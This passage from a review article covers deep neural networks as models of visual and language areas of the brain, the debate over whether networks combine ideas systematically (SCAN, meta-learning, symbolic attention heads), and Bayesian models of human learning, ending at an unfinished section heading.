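Yamins and colleagues then built a deeper network that matched people's performance on the sorting task. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models, and the layer below explained 51.7% in V4. They fitted the network to brain data only in the final regression, yet the order of its layers matched the order of the regions. Shared category distinctions could not fully explain the match, because a hypothetical model given every picture's category predicted IT less well than the network did.

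This result made the method attractive well beyond vision. A researcher could train a network on the task that a brain region seems to serve and then examine the features it learned, instead of guessing which features the region computes. The method also gave connectionists an answer to the old complaint that modellers choose their networks to fit the data.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

Fitting a regression for every site takes a lot of data. Representational similarity analysis avoids this step by comparing relations between pictures instead of individual cells and units. The researcher measures how much the pattern of activity in a brain region differs between each pair of pictures, does the same for a layer of the network, and asks whether the two sets of differences agree. With three pictures, the differences might be:

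| Pair | Difference in the network | Difference in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Dog and car | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Cat and car | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Both systems put dog and cat closest together, but the car is further from the dog in one system and further from the cat in the other. The systems therefore match on two of the three comparisons between pairs, so Kendall's rank correlation, a common measure, is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

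*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 sets of model features with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), using scans of people and recordings from monkeys. It measured how differently each responded to the two pictures in a pair, for all 4,560 pairs of 96 pictures. IT separates living things from objects and groups human faces with animal faces. None of the models that had learned without category labels did this. A network of the 2012 design, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, came closest, and its later layers matched human IT better than its early ones. None of its layers reached the noise ceiling, the best match that noise in the data allows. The researchers then used the features of its seventh layer to train three detectors, for living things, faces and bodies, and these did reach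 it. Weighting the detectors and the network's layers to fit scans of other pictures improved the match further. These additions are weaker evidence than the rest, because the researchers already knew that IT makes such distinctions.

The paper's contrast between supervised and unsupervised models did not hold up. In 2021 Chengxu Zhuang, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained without labels predicted the ventral stream about as well as networks trained with them. The networks trained without labels learned to give similar patterns of activity to two altered copies of the same photograph and different patterns to different photographs. A child could in principle learn this way, which weakens the objection that no child hears a million labels.

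### Do better networks still predict the brain better?

In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) used a public ranking to test whether networks become better models of the brain as engineers make them better at recognition. A network's Brain-Score was the mean of three numbers: how well it predicted responses at 88 sites in V4, how well it did so at 168 sites in IT, and how closely its pattern of difficulty with individual pictures matched that of 1,472 people. Across a wide range of networks, the score rose with accuracy on ImageNet (correlation 0.92). But among networks that named at least 70% of the photographs correctly on the first guess, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that further progress would need guidance from neuroscience. Some smaller networks also scored higher than many of the most accurate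 ones. CORnet-S, a fairly shallow network with feedback loops, was among the top three.

In 2025 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf reported results from more than 600 networks they had trained under controlled conditions, varying the number of weights and the number of pictures. Larger networks kept getting closer to people's pattern of choices, but their predictions of the brain levelled off, confirming the plateau found earlier for cells. Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that networks became worse at predicting IT as they became more accurate on ImageNet. By 2025, then, making a network larger or more accurate did not reliably make it a better model of the visual brain.

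A network's training task appears to matter more. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) compared networks that had the same architecture but were trained on different tasks. V4 usually matched a later layer than V1 did, as expected from the anatomy, but this order disappeared in a network with random weights and in a few trained on simple tasks such as finding edges. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway* (2026) described a network with feedback that learned to predict its next visual input. With little fine-tuning, its units came to resemble cells in several visual areas, including cells that respond to the overall direction of movement. It matched the properties of visual cells, and recordings from mice, better than the comparison networks trained for other goals.

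### Language models and the listening brain

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each word is to come next, given the words before it. The simplest kind counts how often words follow one another in a large body of text. Researchers use a model's estimates to calculate a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about 10 bits. According to the review *Linguistics and human brain* (2026), surprisal reliably predicts brain responses to language, including the N400, an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word.

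Large language models are deep neural networks whose units provide thousands of features for an encoding model. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf, Idan Blank, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings from people reading sentences or listening to stories. The best model, GPT-2 XL, reached nearly 100% of the noise ceiling for sentences, but much less for stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the brain recordings better, with a correlation of 0.44, but skill at other language tasks showed no such relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system may itself be tuned to prediction.

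The "nearly 100%" was measured against a low ceiling. In the larger set of scans the ceiling was a correlation of about 0.32, so a model could reach it while accounting for about a tenth of the variation in the signal. Scans taken a few seconds apart also resemble each other whatever the person is reading, and random splitting had put neighbouring sentences from the same passage in both the training and test data. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues, including Blank, showed that a predictor based only on closeness in time did better than the language models. When they held out whole passages instead, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what GPT-2 XL had explained. Untrained models, which had done surprisingly well in 2021, added nothing beyond length and position.

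Researchers also disagree about why trained models match brain activity. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024) challenges the inference that brains must be predicting the next word. Within a single language model, the layers that best predict the next word are not the ones that best match the brain. Features useful for many language tasks match it well, whether or not they came from training on prediction. A network trained on enough text may simply discover most of the distinctions that matter in language, which the brain also has to make.

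Unlike vision networks, language models have kept getting better at predicting brain activity as they grow, though slowly. In 2023 Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth scanned people for many hours while they listened to stories, and tested the predictions on stories not used to fit the regression, which avoids the timing problem. Prediction accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of weights, improving by about 15% as models grew from 125 million weights to 30 billion. In 2025 a team at Meta won the Algonauts contest, in which entrants predict scans of people watching films, by combining a language network with others for pictures and sound. Its predictions for unfamiliar kinds of film had an average correlation of about 0.21 with the measured signal, before correction for noise.

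A more demanding test is to use a model to control the brain. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design pictures that would excite particular sites in a monkey's V4, and many sites fired more strongly than they had for any natural picture. In 2024 Greta Tuckute, Fedorenko and colleagues did something similar with language. They fitted a model to scans of people reading 1,000 sentences, then searched for new sentences that it predicted would excite or quiet the language areas. Both kinds had the predicted effect when other people read them. These results are unlikely to come from a coincidence in one set of data, but they do not show that the networks compute their responses in the same way as the brain.

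### "Deep problems"

In a well-known critique of the field, *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that a model can predict brain activity without explaining it, just as a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock although the two have different mechanisms. The problem arises because many properties occur together in photographs. If a brain region responds to an animal's shape and a network unit responds to fur, the unit will still predict the region's activity well, because most animals in the pictures have both. A regression can't distinguish a response to shape from a response to fur unless some pictures separate the two.

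In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that gave one object the surface of another. People called a cat's outline filled with elephant skin a cat, but a standard network classified it as an elephant with 64% confidence, and *cat* was not among its top three answers. Training on altered pictures can make networks rely more on shape, but they then tend to use small pieces of the outline rather than the whole shape.

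Similarity analysis has the same weakness. Marin Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, whose position indicated the photograph's category, and trained networks that learned to rely on the patch. They arranged the positions so that the distances between patches corresponded to the differences between categories in monkey IT. The networks matched IT as closely as normal networks did, even though they were not recognizing objects.

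Bowers and colleagues list other experiments that networks fail:

- People who learn a set of simple figures notice when the relation between two parts changes, for instance from above to below. Networks in the same experiment mostly ignored it, even after training on such relations.
- It is harder to judge whether two short lines are aligned when a square surrounds them, but easier again when more squares stand beside it. Standard networks show no such recovery.
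- Networks can learn arbitrary labels for about a million pictures of random static, which no person could.

They also question how much evidence there is. At the time, Brain-Score's ranking for IT was based on three monkeys and two similar sets of pictures. One network ranked among the ten best on one set of V1 data, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another, with 0.245. In their view, networks "account for almost no results from psychological research".

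The benchmarks also exclude some models of vision. Irving Biederman's 1987 recognition-by-components theory describes an object as a few simple parts and the relations between them. A cup and a bucket, for example, may have the same parts but with the handle in different places. Such a description is close to a symbolic structure, and it explains why people notice changes in relations. In 1992 John Hummel and Biederman built a network version, JIM, but it cannot take a photograph as input, so it has no Brain-Score. Deep networks therefore dominate vision research partly because of the chosen test.

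### The replies

James DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues answered that critics had offered no better model. They argued that explaining each effect with its own model and its own special pictures covers almost none of the images people can see, and they cited Newell's 1973 essay against that approach. They began turning the experiments on Bowers's list into public benchmarks. On the one they had finished, which tested how people use the overall shape of an object, some networks already matched people as well as the noise in the data allowed. Two of the studies on the list had never tested people on the same task, and three had measured things such as reaction time, which most networks do not produce in any standard way. Bowers and his colleagues have since released MindSet, a set of test pictures based on 30 findings from psychology.

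Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so the failure of one network does not refute the rest. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) likewise valued them as a general framework that leaves room for individual findings. But, as with Soar, if the framework can express any mechanism, the success of one network does not support the framework either, and the claim that deep networks are the best model of vision has to be about a particular network.

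Some networks reproduce the results of controlled experiments. People are much worse at recognizing faces upside down, and the drop is larger than for other objects. Galit Yovel and Naphtali Abudarham pointed out that networks trained on faces show the same difference, and that researchers can change what a network has seen, which they cannot do with a person. In their response, Bowers and colleagues denied wanting to abandon deep networks. They called the ability to identify photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry" and objected to making it a requirement for models.

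Evidence since then has been mixed. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that larger and more accurate networks use strategies less like people's, though they think better training can correct this. Gokce and Schrimpf found that larger networks make choices more like people's. Both can be true, because a network may confuse the same objects as people do while relying on different parts of the picture. In 2024 Colin Conwell, Talia Konkle and colleagues compared 224 networks with human brain scans and found that very different designs predicted brain activity almost equally well. They suspected that the usual methods are too flexible to tell models apart, which is close to what Bowers had argued.

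A network that only roughly captures the information in a brain region can still be useful. Studies of people had suggested that the perirhinal cortex, next to the end of the ventral stream, helps to tell similar objects apart, but monkeys without it did just as well as healthy ones. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved with a stimulus-computable model of the ventral visual stream* (2023) used a network whose noise-corrected correlations with V4 and IT reached 0.95 and 0.88. Its features predicted the choices of both groups of monkeys, so the tests had probably never required the missing region. This conclusion depends on the network being a fair substitute for the ventral stream on those pictures, but not on it recognizing objects as a monkey does.

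## Can modern networks combine ideas systematically? Tests from 2018 to 2026

By 2017 neural networks were producing the best machine translations, even though almost none of the sentences they translated had appeared in their training data. This seemed to conflict with Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that nothing in a network explains why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. But a network trained on millions of sentences may handle a new one only because it resembles old ones. To test for systematicity, researchers needed new combinations that a learner could get right only by working out how the parts combine.

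### Learning to jump

The philosopher Gareth Evans had described such a test in a 1981 essay. A language with ten names and ten predicates has 100 simple sentences. A speaker could have learned 100 separate meanings, or 20 meanings and a way to combine them. Russin, Williams and colleagues explain in *From Frege to ChatGPT* (2024) that we can tell which by teaching the speaker a new name in one sentence and checking whether they understand it with the other nine predicates.

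Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, gave recurrent networks, which process words one at a time, a test much like this. Their task, SCAN, which they presented at a conference in 2018, has 20,910 commands made from 13 words. The network must turn each command into a series of actions. "Jump around right", for example, means a right turn and a jump, four times over. They tried 180 network designs on each version of the test:

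| Test | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands, after training on the rest | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it alone | 1.2% |

The networks in the last test could not carry out "jump twice", although they had practised "run twice" and "walk around left", and about a tenth of their training consisted of the single command "jump". They probably did better with "turn left" because its action also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left". Even then, one network could follow "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". When Lake and Baroni added 32 different combinations with "jump" to the training, the score on the remaining ones rose to 88.4%. The networks could therefore learn the pattern,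 but they needed far more examples than a person would.

Convolutional networks later did better on SCAN, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests they had not fully mastered any of the rules. In their original paper, Lake and Baroni had proposed a different remedy, which was to train a network on many small problems governed by similar rules so that it might learn how to learn rules.

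### Practice on 100,000 small languages

They reported in *Nature* five years later that this worked. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, first measured how well people do, which earlier arguments had mostly taken for granted. They taught 25 volunteers a small invented language in which words stand for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them:

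| Word | Effect | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dax*, *wif*, *lug*, *zup* | Each names a colour | *dax* | red |
| *fep* | Repeats the colour before it three times | *dax fep* | red red red |
| *blicket* | Puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | *wif blicket dax* | green red green |
| *kiki* | Swaps whatever stands on its two sides | *dax kiki lug* | blue red |

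The volunteers studied 14 examples and then worked out 10 new phrases, such as *wif blicket dax kiki lug*, which means blue green red green. One colour word, like "jump" in SCAN, appeared only by itself in the examples. The volunteers gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. About a quarter of their errors came from giving one colour for each word, as if *fep* or *kiki* named a colour.

Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, in which each word can draw information from the others. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, repeats four steps:

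1. A program invents a language, with random colours for four words and random rules for three others.
2. The network receives examples from the language and a new phrase, all in one long string.
3. It gives the meaning of the phrase, and backpropagation adjusts its weights to reduce the error.
4. The program moves on to another language.

The network trained on 100,000 languages, going through the full set 50 times. Its weights stayed fixed during the final test, so it could learn a new language only from the examples in its input. To make it err as people do, Lake and Baroni replaced some of the correct answers in training with human-like mistakes, in about the proportions they had observed.

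The trained network was right 82.4% of the time, close to people's 80.7%. On answers longer than any in the examples, it scored 77.8%, compared with 72.5% for people. Training a network in a similar way cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99% to 0.2%.

Lake and Baroni also built a symbolic model that knew the correct rules and made the same kinds of mistakes as people. It predicted the volunteers' answers as well as the network did. The network did better only on a second task, in which people guessed the meanings of phrases without any examples. The network had trained on other volunteers' guesses, while the symbolic model had only three built-in tendencies, such as giving different phrases different meanings.

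Lake and Baroni wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and Smolensky called the result a "breakthrough in the ability to train networks to be systematic". Lake and Baroni also reported that the network still failed every SCAN command that required longer sequences than those in training, and they did not expect it to handle languages unlike those it had been trained on.

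### Testing the trained network again

In June 2026 Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas published new tests of the 2023 network in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They used the version that Lake and Baroni had trained on correct answers only, because it had scored highest. They generated 100 random phrases in the language above and tested each with every assignment of words to colours. The network solved 51 phrases under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

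One phrase the network solved only sometimes was *wif blicket zup kiki zup fep*, where *zup* is the word that the examples show only by itself. If *zup* means yellow, the answer is yellow yellow yellow green yellow green. The network could solve the same phrase with *zup* in place of *wif*. With *wif*, it gave the intended answer in 46% of the assignments, but in only 16% when the missing colour was yellow. Shuffling the examples, which Lake suggested in correspondence, raised the 46% to 64%. The order of the examples therefore affected the network's accuracy, although it has nothing to do with what the words mean.

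They then changed how many times *fep* repeats a colour. In training, rules had always produced between two and eight colours. The network got steadily worse as the number approached eight, and it failed at one and nine. Outside the training range, it could not even copy an answer given in its examples. When they trained a new network without any rules that produced four colours, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though its training included rules that produced both fewer and more colours than that.

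Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, looked for failures within the range covered by training. They trained their own copy of the network, which got 95.2% of new phrases right on Lake and Baroni's validation languages. This was a fairly easy test, because 178 of the 200 languages combined three forms of rule that had already occurred together in training. Accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word phrases to 64.5% on eight-word phrases, although training had included both lengths.

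Their most damaging test used two familiar rules, one that swaps what stands on its two sides and one that keeps the order. The network could reproduce every example it received. It was then tested on phrases that applied three rules, alternating between the two. When the researchers tested the two parts of such a phrase separately, the network got both right in at least 98.8% of cases. When they gave it the whole phrase, it was never right if the swapping rule came first and last, and right 2.6% of the time if the order-keeping rule did. In phrases of the first kind, it mostly answered as if the swapping rule applied all three times. Lake and Baroni's caveat about unfamiliar languages does not cover this failure, because the network had practised with phrases of this length and rules of this form.

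*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) suggests how a network could handle new words so well and chains of rules so poorly. It examines how a smaller transformer scored 98% on a similar task. If the network's examples include *dax blicket lug* = red blue red, and it has to interpret *wif blicket dax*, it records that red came from the first word of the example and blue from the third. It then looks up the colours of the first and third words in the new phrase, green and red, and outputs them in the same order, which gives green red green. This works for any colours and any rule with an example to copy from. If the 2023 network works the same way, it could fill new words into known patterns without being able to work out what several rules do together.

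Lake and Baroni appear not to have published a reply to either set of tests. They could fairly object that neither team gave the new phrases to people, who also made mistakes on the original ones. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and it is hard to imagine a person who can repeat a colour three or five times but not four. The new tests are evidence against the claim that the network follows rules, but until someone tries them on people, they are weaker evidence about whether it makes the same kinds of mistakes as people.

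### Why a perfect score would not settle it

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that the 2023 study answered the wrong question. Fodor and Pylyshyn had accepted that a network could behave systematically, and asked for an explanation of why every mind does. Suppose the speakers of a tiny language have exactly four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A network could store these as a list and never make a mistake, but the list would not explain why every speaker has all four, because a list of three would be just as easy to store. A theory can explain why they all do by giving the relation *R* two places that any name can fill. A symbolic theorist could still build a mind that lacks *bRa*, but would have to add a special restriction.

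Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, agrees that high benchmark scores cannot meet the challenge, because the challenge was partly theoretical. But he thinks the argument moves too quickly from the uncontroversial claim that thoughts have parts people can recombine to Fodor's conclusion that people think in a private mental language made of symbols. He thinks a defender of networks can reject that inference.

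Lake and Baroni offer a partial explanation. They suggest that people may become systematic through practice, as children get better at learning words and students learn algebra or programming. This would explain why adults are systematic without assuming that symbols are built into the mind. But the explanation works only if practice on some combinations carries over to others, and the failed chains are evidence that it did not carry over far in this network. Willkomm and colleagues point out that training the network on such chains would add one more practised pattern, but not the ability to derive new ones.

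### A circuit for recognizing a pattern

If scores cannot show whether a network uses rules, researchers can look inside it. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined Llama3-70B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. They gave it two groups of three words that followed the same pattern, either ABA or ABB, and asked it to complete a third group. The words were random, so the model could not rely on familiar combinations. It answered correctly 95% of the time.

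Transformers move information between words through components called attention heads, each of which selects certain words and passes on something about them. Yang and colleagues identified three kinds of head that work in sequence. Given *cat table cat*, *sun shoe sun* and *door apple*, the model proceeds roughly like this:

1. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* link the last word of each complete group to the matching word before it. They pass on mainly that word's place in the group, which marks the last word as an A.
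2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* look back at how the complete groups ended and predict another A.
3. In the late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that fills the place of A in the unfinished group and produce *door*.

The evidence came from transplanting activity between two prompts:

| Pattern | First group | Second group | Unfinished group | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
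| ABA | cat table cat | sun shoe sun | door apple | door |
| ABB | table cat cat | shoe sun sun | apple door | door |

The complete groups end in the same words in both prompts, and the correct answer is the same. Yang and colleagues ran the model on the second prompt, saved the output of one head, and inserted it while the model processed the first prompt. If the head carried only the word *cat* or *door*, the answer should stay *door*. If it carried the abstract role B, the answer should shift towards *apple*. They measured the shift by:

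$$s = (a' - d') - (a - d)$$

Here $a$ and $d$ are the model's scores for *apple* and *door* before the transplant, and $a'$ and $d'$ are the scores after it. If *apple* rises from 5 to 8 while *door* falls from 9 to 6, then $s$ is 2 − (−4) = 6. Only a small share of the heads had a clear effect, and they were in the expected layers. When the researchers switched off the heads with the highest scores, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all of the other heads in the same layers to get the same drop.

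This is strong evidence that the model represents A and B separately from the words, at least for this puzzle. The transplants used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, and the puzzle had only two patterns. The roles were also not entirely abstract, because the output of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular word.

### Where the symbols come from

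Nobody designed Llama to have these heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on similar puzzles to find out when such mechanisms develop. They replaced the network's internal representation of A with that of B, or the reverse, and measured how often the network switched to the answer the other pattern required, which they called the flip rate.

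| Training | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 examples or more | 100% |
| 100 different words, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 different words, 10 patterns | 95% |
| Every word always in the same role | Near 0% |

The networks trained with only 100 words and two patterns solved new puzzles well despite their low flip rate. They used another method, which failed when Li and Webb trained them with each word tied to one role and then reversed the roles. With much longer training, networks of this kind also developed the symbol-like mechanism. The mechanism also appeared in multilayer perceptrons, which are much simpler networks without attention heads, so it does not depend on the transformer's design.

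This finding helps both sides of the 1988 dispute. Networks can develop something like symbols without having them built in, which Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers had often doubted. But whether a given network does so depends on its training, so its architecture alone does not guarantee it.

### Replace, implement or approximate

Researchers who accept these results still disagree about what they mean. One reading is that networks implement symbols, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said they might. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues give this reading the most support in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They tried to rebuild the internal representations of trained networks from an equation that binds each item to its position by Smolensky's tensor product, then stretches and rotates the result. When they replaced the networks' representations with the equation's output,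 behaviour changed little or not at all, both in small networks and in seven language models.

The researchers could also edit a single binding. After a network had processed "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved *clever* from the doctor to the lawyer in its representation, and the network behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Fodor and McLaughlin had objected in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product exist only in the theorist's analysis. That objection is harder to maintain if changing one part changes the network's behavior as predicted. Smolensky, one of the study's four authors, had waited more than 30 years for this result. The result shows how networks represent structure, though, and a network could represent a phrase correctly and still apply the wrong rule to it.

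At the other extreme, networks might make symbols unnecessary. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues partly support this view in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). People's ability to combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn quickly had led psychologists to infer that the mind uses symbols. Networks can now do these things too. A language model can prove in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have been in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such abilities no longer show that the mind works by manipulating symbols. They still use symbolic systems to describe the problems that minds solve, which is Marr's computational level, but expect networks to describe how minds solve them. They note that the case for symbolic processes would revive if interpretability research found that networks succeed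 by implementing symbols.

Millière defends a third reading, in which networks bind items to roles in a "fuzzy" way. A variable in a symbolic program works the same way whatever its value, whereas the separation of role and item in a network is a matter of degree. This could explain why both people and language models judge the logic of an argument better when its content is familiar and plausible. Yang and colleagues make the same connection and suggest that the brain too may process symbols only approximately.

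The approximate reading fits most of the evidence from language models, including the traces of particular words that Yang and colleagues found. It fits less well with the networks trained by meta-learning, which failed on whole phrases after getting the parts right, as if they had no general rule to approximate. These networks had only about 1.4 million weights and were trained on one artificial task, so their failures do not show that a large language model would fail in the same way. The success of language models also does not explain how a child becomes systematic, because the models learned from trillions of words, including computer code and mathematics, while Griffiths and colleagues estimate a person's language experience at 10 to 100 million words.

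## Programs and networks compete to predict human behaviour, 2000 to 2026

People learn a language from far fewer words than a language model does, and they often draw firm conclusions from a handful of examples. *How to Grow a Mind*, by Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues, describes the puzzle as how minds reach conclusions that go so far beyond the available data. From about 2000, a group of psychologists explained this with probability theory. Their Bayesian models treat a learner as weighing several possible explanations and shifting belief towards those that fit the evidence. The explanations are often rules, grammars or family trees, so symbolic structures came back into psychology while production systems were declining there.

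### Rules with probabilities attached

The models take their name from Bayes' rule, which gives the belief a learner should have in a hypothesis $h$ after seeing data $d$:

$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The prior, $P(h)$, is how plausible the hypothesis was before seeing the data. The likelihood, $P(d\mid h)$, is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. The denominator adds up the product of prior and likelihood for every hypothesis, so that the updated beliefs sum to 1.

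Joshua Tenenbaum studied a guessing game that suits the method. Someone thinks of a rule that picks out certain numbers from 1 to 100, then gives random examples of them. Suppose a player considers only two rules, and thinks "even numbers" nine times as likely as "powers of two". The first example is 16. There are 50 even numbers, so the likelihood under that rule is 1/50. There are six powers of two, starting from 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so the likelihood is 1/6. Multiplying each rule's initial probability by its likelihood gives 0.9 × 1/50 = 0.018 for even numbers and 0.1 × 1/6 ≈ 0.017 for powers of two, which leaves the player undecided. If the next two examples are 8 and 2, the likelihoods become 1/50³ and 1/6³, and "powers of two" becomes the more probable rule.

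| Rule | Prior | Belief after 16 | Belief after 16, 8 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 90% | 52% | 2% |
| Powers of two | 10% | 48% | 98% |

Three examples are enough because an even-number rule would rarely produce three powers of two in a row. The player's confidence that 10 also fits drops from 52% to 2%. Each rule either includes or excludes 10, but confidence is a matter of degree because the player is unsure which rule is right. Connectionists had long complained that symbolic models could not generalize in this graded way. McClelland (2010) accepted that "statistical and symbolic approaches can easily coexist", but still thought that symbols only approximate what happens in the mind.

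### The 2010 exchange

In 2010 *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published the arguments for probabilistic and connectionist models together. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010) argued in *Probabilistic models of cognition* that modellers should start from the problem the mind has to solve, which is Marr's computational level, and work out the ideal solution. They should then look for mental procedures that approximate it, and then for neurons that carry out those procedures. Connectionists start from networks of neuron-like units, and Griffiths and colleagues objected that this commits them to one kind of representation, a pattern over many units, before they know what the task requires.

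Bayesian modellers can try several kinds of structure and see which fits. In one experiment, people learned that horses, cows and dolphins share some property and judged whether all mammals have it. A model that arranged the animals in a family tree matched these judgements better than one that placed them on a two-dimensional map. When the question was whether an artifact found near Houston, Durham and Orlando would also turn up near all major American cities, the map did better. Griffiths and colleagues argued that a child who hears that dolphins are mammals can move them to another branch of the tree at once, whereas a network cannot easily be reorganized after one sentence.

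Rumelhart and McClelland argued in 1986 that rules may be patterns psychologists notice in behaviour, not parts of the mechanism that produces it. *Letting structure emerge* (McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues, 2010) extended this argument to hypotheses and even speech sounds. There is almost no *t* in a spoken "softly" but more of one in "swiftly", so a theory that must decide whether the *t* is there starts from the wrong units.

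McClelland and colleagues' main example was a mistake that babies make. Babies of eight to ten months who have repeatedly found a toy under one lid reach for that lid again, even after watching someone hide the toy under another. Jean Piaget thought babies this age did not yet understand that objects exist independently of the baby's own actions. McClelland and colleagues preferred a model in which the memory of earlier reaches competes with the sight of the toy being hidden. As this model predicts, experimenters can make the mistake appear or disappear by changing the delay, the number of earlier reaches or how eye-catching the lids are. Babies sometimes reach back to the first lid even when nobody has hidden a toy, which Piaget's explanation cannot account for.

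They also cited an experiment on learning causes, in which people with time to think drew the conclusions that follow from probability theory. When people had to respond very quickly to events with the same statistics, they seemed to learn by something more like small changes to connection weights. The ideal solution is the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the difference. Griffiths and colleagues could accept this, since they expected several procedures to approximate one ideal. But the example limits what their own experiments prove, because the tree describes how people's judgements about mammals are related, and a network can produce the same pattern without storing a tree. Rumelhart's network of plants and animals did this when it learned to separate birds from fish.

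In 2011 the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a different criticism of Bayesian models in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* They argued that Bayes' rule is simple arithmetic, so the explanations depend mostly on the modeller's choice of hypotheses and priors, and that few modellers had independent evidence for those choices. In the guessing game, for example, if the player starts out thinking the two rules equally likely, belief in "powers of two" after the single example 16 is 89% instead of 48%. A modeller who has seen the players' answers can choose a prior that fits them. Jones and Love wanted Bayesian models tied to mental processes and to measurements of what people encounter. Nick Chater, Tenenbaum and colleagues replied that the "fundamentalists" did not exist, because Bayesian modellers already worked on mechanisms and tested their assumptions about representation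 against rivals. That was true of the comparison between the tree and the map but less true of models with a single set of hypotheses, to which the criticism still applies.

### Learning a character from one drawing

The most persuasive demonstration came in 2015, when Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published a model called Bayesian program learning in *Science*. They used 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. The model represents a character as a small program for drawing it, which specifies the strokes, the simple pen movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to earlier ones. The model learned its priors, which describe how common different movements and arrangements are, from 30 of the alphabets. Given one picture of an unfamiliar character, it searches for programs that could have drawn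 it, then calculates how likely those programs would be to produce each new picture.

In the test, a learner saw one new character and had to find it among 20 characters from the same alphabet in another person's handwriting.

| Learner | Errors |
|---|---|
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Network trained to judge whether two pictures show the same character | 8.0% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |
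| Deep network combined with a hierarchy of categories | 34.8% |

The model could also draw new versions of a character. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison with networks was uneven, because the model's makers had built in the idea of strokes and it had learned from records of the pen's movements, while the networks had only the finished pictures. The result shows how much a learner gains from knowing how things are made, but it leaves open whether a network could acquire that knowledge.

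Networks soon caught up in error rate. In 2017 Pranav Shyam, Shubham Gupta and Ambedkar Dukkipati reported a network that compares two pictures by examining parts of each in turn, with an error rate of 1.5%. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum replied in a 2019 review that the network had been trained on an enlarged set of characters. Networks trained only on the original set still did clearly worse than people, and few researchers had tried to build one network that could also draw characters and divide them into strokes.

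The symbolic approach had its own difficulty because the number of possible programs grows very rapidly with their length. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* describes a learner that reduces the search by looking for programs that revise other programs. On 100 rules for turning one list into another, this learner matched people's progress better than rival models, with far less searching. One rival was Codex, a language model trained on computer code, which had to write a Python function from the same examples.

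### Centaur

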